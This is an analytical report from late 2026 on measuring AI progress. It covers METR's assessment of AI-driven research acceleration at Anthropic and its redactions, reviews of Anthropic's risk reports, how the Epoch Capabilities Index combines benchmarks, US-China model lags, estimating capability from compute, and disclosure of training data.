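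The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

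Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. An earlier Anthropic model report had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7, and he says the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Outsiders could not have made that correction, because a company's internal models can be months ahead of the ones it sells.

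METR is much less certain about how much of the acceleration came from AI. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, and thought that other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

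For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The report opens with such a disclosure. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. A table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

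According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that might help its rivals move faster. This is plausible. A chart showing which training methods had produced the largest gains would be very useful to OpenAI or Google, and copying those methods would speed up the race. But the same reason could justify redacting almost any detailed evidence about research, including evidence that might embarrass the company, and readers cannot check how Anthropic applied it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the assessment. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

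Seeing the missing evidence might not have persuaded everyone. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### How much of the acceleration came from research compute

According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But developers also use compute for experiments that test which ideas are worth putting into a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR did not rule out this second use as an explanation, and that counting it reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

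Tadepalli borrows a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In it, progress in software depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on research compute:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have more ideas to test, so extra compute becomes more valuable. If the price of compute stays the same, the company does best in this model by buying *K* times as much, and progress also becomes *K* times as fast. For progress to double, AI doubles effective labour, which multiplies progress by 1.46, and the company doubles research compute, which multiplies it by another 1.37. Tadepalli therefore gives labour 55 percent of the credit and compute 45 percent. Dividing METR's 80 percent in this proportion attributes 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to research compute, with the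 remaining 20 percent due to other causes.

Some of METR's interviews support him. One Anthropic researcher reported being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. A company whose staff are short of compute for experiments has a good reason to give them more.

His argument assumes that Anthropic could get that compute at a steady price, which he accepts is probably false. Extra chips have to come from a tight market or from customers who would have paid to use them. The table shows how much this matters, based on Tadepalli's equation and the assumption that AI has made labour four times as productive. The growth in research compute is on top of its usual growth.

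| Extra growth in research compute | AI's share if only AI and compute matter | AI's share if other causes account for 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 55% | 44% |
| Twofold | 71% | 57% |
| 1.5-fold | 81% | 65% |
| None | 100% | 80% |

Tadepalli claims that AI's share falls below half, which would require research compute to grow about 2.8-fold beyond its usual trend. He calculates that AI's share could stay at 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the increase in compute that a steady price would justify, which he finds hard to believe of a company that must constantly decide how to use its chips. But his calculation seems to omit other causes. If they account for 20 percent, as METR's estimate implies, AI's share under the same cost assumption is closer to 65 percent.

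Published figures up to mid-2026 give his argument little support. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, and spending in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier, with no obvious break from the trend. A surge in research compute during those months would probably have reduced the compute available for customers, at a time when sales were growing faster than the compute bill. Spending rose much more steeply in the third quarter, but part of that increase came from higher rental prices. None of these totals separates research compute from compute for customers, so they are evidence against a large surge in research compute but don't rule it out.

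Another check is how much more productive AI would need to make researchers to speed up software progress two or three times. If compute grows in step with labour, they need to be only two or three times as productive. Cotra instead assumes that compute stays on its old trend and that labour and compute matter equally, so researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive. She thinks the gain may now need to be about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models.

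Taken literally, their answers favour Cotra's version, but people are bad at judging such things and the question is easy to misunderstand. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a fourfold gain, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Greenblatt thought at the time that Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached even that.

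METR and Tadepalli may also define AI's share differently. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. Counted that way, AI caused the full 80 percent. Tadepalli credits each input separately, which is more useful for predicting what would happen if a government limited research compute.

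According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. A monthly series of Anthropic's research compute would do more to settle the question than any refinement of the model. METR reviewed internal compute data, but the public has no such series.

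### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what was being withheld from the public. METR had been working towards this kind of access for a year. It said its practices at the time would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

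In its progress report the following month, METR (2025) said it planned to assess each developer as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into regular public assessments of the industry. It carried out such an assessment with four developers in early 2026, and the companies approved which non-public evidence it published. Covering four developers reduced the risk of mistaking one company's habits for the industry's. The assessment at Anthropic covered only one company but went much deeper, and Anthropic also had the final say over what evidence readers saw.

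In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Much of the argument relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. METR had found in its own research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

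METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Given only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, so someone who read only the conclusion would have been right to believe it but would have had inadequate grounds.

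METR published a second review to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the staff survey, internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Counting redactions can therefore make a report look more open than it is, because the count misses evidence that the company left out entirely.

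METR saw both the public and private versions of the August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

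The public sentence contained nothing false, but a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was some way below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What an assessor can settle

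Assessors with access are most useful for checking claims against records. They can find out whether a survey summary matches the answers, whether an unreleased model scored what the company says it did, or whether a public estimate sounds more certain than the private one behind it. An assessor who could see Anthropic's job records could likewise confirm its 6 percent figure, repeat the calculation for other weeks and work out how much the figure changes under a different definition of safety. METR's published work does not do this, so for now readers have to take Anthropic's word for it.

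Access helps less with claims about causes. METR had eleven weeks and data that no outsider had seen before, and it still called the 80 percent figure a guess. Readers have to take that figure largely on trust because Anthropic redacted the reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which leaves readers in much the same position with METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. METR's independence is a reason to take both judgments seriously, but it does not let anyone else test them.

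An assessor may also struggle to tell whether it has seen everything, because it can ask for a missing file only if it has reason to think the file exists. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements like those Anthropic published in September. Evaluators who stayed for months could compare one week's compute with another's, and several organisations could check one another's conclusions. Other developers' rate of progress would still be unknown, and METR's figures of 1.4 for all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic alone do not settle whether Anthropic is unusual.

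## Comparing how capable the developers' models are

Both of METR's estimates of how much progress has sped up rely on combining scores from many benchmarks into one number. Observers use the same method to estimate which developer is ahead and by how many months. Single benchmarks are a poor basis for this. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, with the best models scoring close to the maximum, and two models have often not been tested on the same benchmarks.

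### From many tests to one scale

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 78 percent on a competition mathematics test and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a harder one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses many such comparisons to work out how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

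*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The slope α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve that keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

Here is a small example with invented scores, in which both tests have a slope of 2:

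| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | 12% |
| Y | 73% | not tested |
| Z | not tested | 27% |

X's score of 88 percent on the easy test puts it one unit above that test, because σ(2 × 1) is 0.88. Its score of 12 percent on the hard test puts it one unit below that test, so the hard test is two units more difficult than the easy one. Y is half a unit above the easy test. Z is half a unit below the hard test, so it is one and a half units above the easy one. Z is therefore one unit more capable than Y, although the two never took the same test.

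The real calculation also has to estimate the slopes, so it needs far more data. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a program adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. They set zero at the difficulty of an old, easy benchmark, which gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index.

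A score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human programmer needs.

The index is least precise for the strongest models, because they get nearly everything right on most of the tests. On a test with a slope of 2, going from 50 to 51 percent adds about half a point on the ECI, while going from 98 to 99 percent adds about 8 points, even though a single wrongly marked answer on a 100-question test could account for the change. METR's time horizon estimates have the same problem. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.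 The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the result to 8 or 20 hours.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than the formula predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for about 81 percent of the variation between models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with a measure built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions, and found a correlation of 0.95. Much of that agreement probably comes from the large differences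 between old and new models, so it is weaker evidence about how the current leaders rank.

Google DeepMind paid for the research behind the index, and some of its staff co-authored that research, although the index ranks Google's models against those of its rivals. Epoch AI says it has full rights over the index, and it publishes the code, so others can repeat the calculation.

### Anthropic's private version of the index

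METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, whose scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch's. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online note on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and only a few models and benchmarks link Anthropic's version to Epoch's public data.

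Errors tend to be large when few models link the tests. In the example above, only X connected Y with Z. If X had done unusually badly on the hard test, that test would have looked harder than it was and Z would have looked too capable. A similar error in linking Anthropic's tests to the public ones would shift many of Anthropic's scores at once.

The two versions also measure different mixtures of skills. Suppose a new model is 20 points better than GPT-5 at coding and 10 points better at everything else. It would score about 165 on an index that gives coding half the weight and about 169 on one that gives coding nine-tenths. Anthropic may also unintentionally build models that do especially well on the tests its own staff use every day.

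Comparing Anthropic's scores with one another is safer, because the ratio between an earlier and a later rate of progress does not depend on the unit, although it does depend on where the analyst divides the series. For Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.86 if the series is divided at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it is divided at Opus 4.6, the next model in the Opus line. Ho and colleagues tried a similar procedure on simulated data. Under moderate noise it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but on average it also found an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that contained none. They recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation. METR did roughly this when it went to Anthropic to look for other evidence.

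### Turning a gap into months

The highest score on the public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That month, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At this rate, one point represents about 26 days of progress, and a 7-point gap represents six months.

Real models do not arrive at a steady rate, however, and an exact match for a lagging model's score rarely exists. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways around this. An analyst can count from the release of a slightly stronger model, which tends to make the lag too short, or from the release of a slightly weaker one, which tends to make it too long, or can fit smooth trends and compare those. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has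 a score of 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Its lag comes out differently each way:

| Method | Compared with | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly stronger model | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Slightly weaker model | GPT-5 (150.0), August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 14 points a year | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7), a leading model in April 2026 | 5.3 months |

The same choice affects Epoch's published averages. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. Closed models had not sped up enough to explain the difference. The top score rose by about 6 points in the five months from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, which is still about 14 points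 a year. A likelier explanation is that Epoch counts back to the first closed model that equalled or beat the open one. Because scores rise in jumps, that closed model was often already several points better. Four months and seven months are therefore both correct descriptions of the same data.

The gap between two models' scores is less uncertain than the intervals for the individual scores suggest. Epoch's intervals for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlap. But if Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of a hard benchmark, both scores are too high, and the difference between them hardly changes. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch's 90% interval for the average gap was only 7 to 11 points.

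### Why the choice of tests matters more

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about as capable as GPT-5, then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old.

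CAISI's formula resembles Epoch's, but it uses the results on individual questions instead of each benchmark's average. It also has no slope, so the probability that a model solves a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales the capability scores so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving.

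The gap was very different from one benchmark to another:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, private (rewriting software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

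V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the public science and mathematics tests but was far behind it on the two tests whose questions are not public. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, or their questions may have leaked into its training data. The public tests are also easier, and when every model scores over 90 percent, the scores can't differ much. Selective reporting and a badly configured model are poor explanations, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

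CAISI belongs to a government that sees itself as competing with China, so it is not neutral. The Decoder suggests that it probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap while CAISI's shows a widening one. Outsiders cannot resolve this by examining PortBench, because its questions are kept secret to prevent developers from training on them.

Gaps stated in percent are even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, down from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Such a figure depends heavily on the test. V4 Pro was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 34 behind on PortBench, and the GPQA-Diamond gap would have shrunk as both models approached the maximum score,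 regardless of how their real abilities changed.

### The gaps in 2026

The leading American developers are too close together for the ECI to rank them with confidence. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, a lead of less than two months. Epoch also scores single subjects on the same scale. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning it did as well as expected of a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, which put Anthropic ahead by two or three months.

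By 23 October the order had changed slightly. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in joint first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 both at 166. Google had not been so close to first place since February. Fable 5.1's score is two points higher than in Jaeho Lee's comparison, probably because Epoch recalculates every score when new results arrive. That difference is as large as the lead Lee reported for Astra.

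The next releases left OpenAI and Anthropic in front. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models had the highest ECI scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. It also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, but found it weak at software engineering. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

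The gap with Chinese developers is larger and easier to measure. Epoch AI finds that American companies developed every model that has been at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, ranging from four to fourteen months. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so the gap between closed and open models is now largely the same as the gap between American and Chinese models.

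Government testers have focused on hacking skills, where a capable model that anyone can download is most worrying. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Barry measured its successor for Epoch in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lags in the two CAISI rows on GLM-5.2 are calculated here from the release dates of the American models that CAISI judged similar to it.

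| Models behind the frontier | Evaluator | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023, average | Epoch AI | General | 7 months |
| Open-weight models since January 2026, average | Edwards and Emberson | General | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | General | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
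| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

This table is not good evidence of a trend. CAISI's general lag fell from eight months to six between April and June, but the results it listed for GLM-5.2 include no abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.3 seems further behind on hacking than GLM-5.2, but Epoch and the two governments used different tests. AISI's comparison is better evidence of change, because one organisation made both measurements. It found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2. This narrowing may not last. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in July performed significantly below the newest leading models.

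Small details of a test can affect the results too. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions and reports that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. According to the Epoch AI guide to the index, open-weight developers seem to tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

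The general comparisons suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months. That is also an estimate of how long only a few American companies have a new ability before others can download something similar, though those others still need the chips to run it.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these comparisons use models that an evaluator could access. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. For example, Epoch's data include a mathematical research system from Google DeepMind that is marked "unreleased" and has no ECI score.

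Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much this can matter. Anthropic held it back from general release when it announced the model in April 2026, but CAISI was able to test it, and published the results in July alongside those for the newest Claude Opus model and GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 80% | 61% | 78% |
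| ExploitBench (attacking a browser's code) | 57% | 38% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 66% | 48% | 71% |

Anyone who judged Anthropic by Opus 4.8 would have greatly underestimated it on all three tests. They would have been less wrong about the industry as a whole, because GPT-5.5 was almost as good as the restricted model, Mythos Preview, at rewriting software and slightly better at the security puzzles. Mythos Preview was far ahead of both other models only on ExploitBench.

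CAISI also ran these tests with some of the safeguards switched off, so that filters would not block the models' answers. A private tester who uses a public version, which has those filters, may measure what a customer can get from the model instead of what the developer can do with it.

Even a modest delay before release can make a public ranking wrong. If scores rise 14 points a year and a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, its best internal model will be about 3.5 points ahead of its best public one. That is more than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on the public index, so whichever ranks lower could have the better model internally. Delays can also distort the comparison with China. If American developers held models back for three months and Chinese developers for one, the real gap would be two months longer than the public one. Tech Jack Solutions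 reports a similar warning from Epoch that the true lag of open-weight models may exceed four months for this reason.

Nobody outside the companies has a regular series of scores for internal models, though METR saw Anthropic's during its assessment. In December 2026 Anthropic published figures on how well its models, including some unreleased ones, predict text. OpenAI has proposed this measure as a basis for limits on AI. The figures are a start, but they can't be converted into points on the ECI, and only Anthropic can repeat the measurement on its unreleased models.

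### Inferring capability from compute

Compute can be a misleading guide to capability. Outsiders who can't test models often use it anyway, and assume that the company with the most chips or the largest training run has the best model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

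*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure covers all of training, including the later stages in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. But the word "most" allows for exceptions, which could be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, replied that he thinks the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 operations. No outsider has checked the statement, although during its assessment METR saw data on the compute used in each main stage of training.

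Nesov's own guesses show how far wrong a careful outsider can be. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, or the work of about 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov halved the estimate of chips to about 25,000 H100s and cut the number of operations roughly fourfold. The number of operations fell by more because Nesov now assumes that Anthropic trained with 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, and an H100 does half as many 16-bit operations a second. A figure such as 10^26 is therefore ambiguous unless the developer says what kind of operation it is counting.

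Even an exact figure for compute would be a rough guide to capability. Ho and colleagues relate the two like this:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*F* is the training compute, and *k* is how much capability extra compute adds. *b* is the quality of the algorithms, which rises as developers find better ones. The researchers estimate *k* at about 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained by the same recipe at different sizes. At that value, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 points on the public index, which is eight months of progress at the recent rate. Doubling the compute adds about 3 points.

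These effects are small compared with the differences in compute that earlier estimates found between the leaders. OpenAI probably had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If both had put the same share of their compute into one training run and had equally good algorithms, OpenAI's model would have scored less than 2 points higher. An evaluator's choice of tests can make a bigger difference than that.

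By the same estimate, better algorithms add about 0.3 units, or 7 points, a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold every year. The estimate is very uncertain, because results from the three Llama families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. If the central figure is right, algorithms account for a little over half of recent progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60 or 80 percent, and Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capability in recent years.

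Comparing models from different companies makes the weakness of the inference plain. These are Epoch AI's figures:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

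DeepSeek-V3.2, released nearly three years after GPT-4, used a fifth of the compute and scored 20 points higher. Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute.

Ordinary algorithmic progress cannot explain that last comparison. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4, and a sixfold annual improvement would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.7 in that time. Epoch labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", so some of the difference may be the kind of error Kaplan described. xAI may also have used its compute inefficiently. Moonshot may have tuned its model to the benchmarks, or trained it partly on the output of stronger models, in which case other companies' compute contributed to the model's score.

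Compute is still worth tracking for other reasons. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company with few chips cannot serve many customers however good its model is. But estimating compute is a weak substitute for testing a model. If an observer overestimates the compute behind an unreleased model by a factor of four, the formula will overestimate its capability by between 5 and 6 points, or almost five months. If the developer has found a better algorithm and kept it secret, the formula will underestimate the model's capability, and neither satellite images nor sales records will reveal the error.

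## Finding out who controls training data

Better training data, like a better algorithm, can make a model more capable without any change to the developer's chips. Data is also much harder to observe than chips. A company can copy a dataset without a physical delivery that monitors could count, and the owner may never notice because the original is untouched.

Data has no common unit of value either. Developers usually measure text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Suppose one company has 20 trillion tokens of web pages, while another has 15 trillion tokens of web pages and 10 billion tokens of problems that engineers and doctors wrote and solved for it. The second company has fewer tokens, and the expert work is under 0.1 percent of its total, but that work may make its model better than the first company's.

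The data that gives a developer an advantage is mostly private, since rivals can crawl the public web too. Conversations with users are one example. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that since September 2025 Anthropic may train on people's conversations with Claude unless they opt out, whereas previously they had to opt in. Google has records of what people search for, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* covers testimony that Google used search data to train its Gemini models. Developers also license archives, pay professionals to write tasks and train on the output of other models. Outsiders learn about these sources mainly from court cases and from what developers publish, either by choice or because the law requires it.

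### Scoring developers on what they publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, compares how much information AI companies publish about their main models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough. Twenty of the indicators cover data, including the five largest sources of licensed data, what the developer paid for it, and the size of the whole dataset. Nine cover compute, and the others range from safety tests to terms of use.

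Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, raised the average. The other ten companies averaged about 30.

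The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but no longer does.

Among the subjects companies disclosed least about were training data, training compute, how people use the models and the economic effects of that use. Companies disclosed more about tests of capability and risk, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers of a benchmark score usually can't tell whether the questions were in the training data.

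A transparency score measures how many subjects a company has explained, not how much data it has, how good the data is or whether the explanations are true. Naming a pirate library as a main source would earn the same point as naming a licensed archive. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing the water used in a training run adds as much to the score as disclosing the size of the dataset. Wan and colleagues report that companies that wrote their own reports and worked with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the score partly reflects the effort a company puts into reporting.

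### The European Union's training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form. The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The Commission also hopes it will make markets more competitive by showing who trains on user data or on the output of other companies' models.

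OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what a leading developer does with the form:

| Part of the form | What it asks for | Answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model, languages, latest date of collection, and size in one of three bands for each type of data | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video; some data from as late as August 2026 |
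| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with a description of the rest | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
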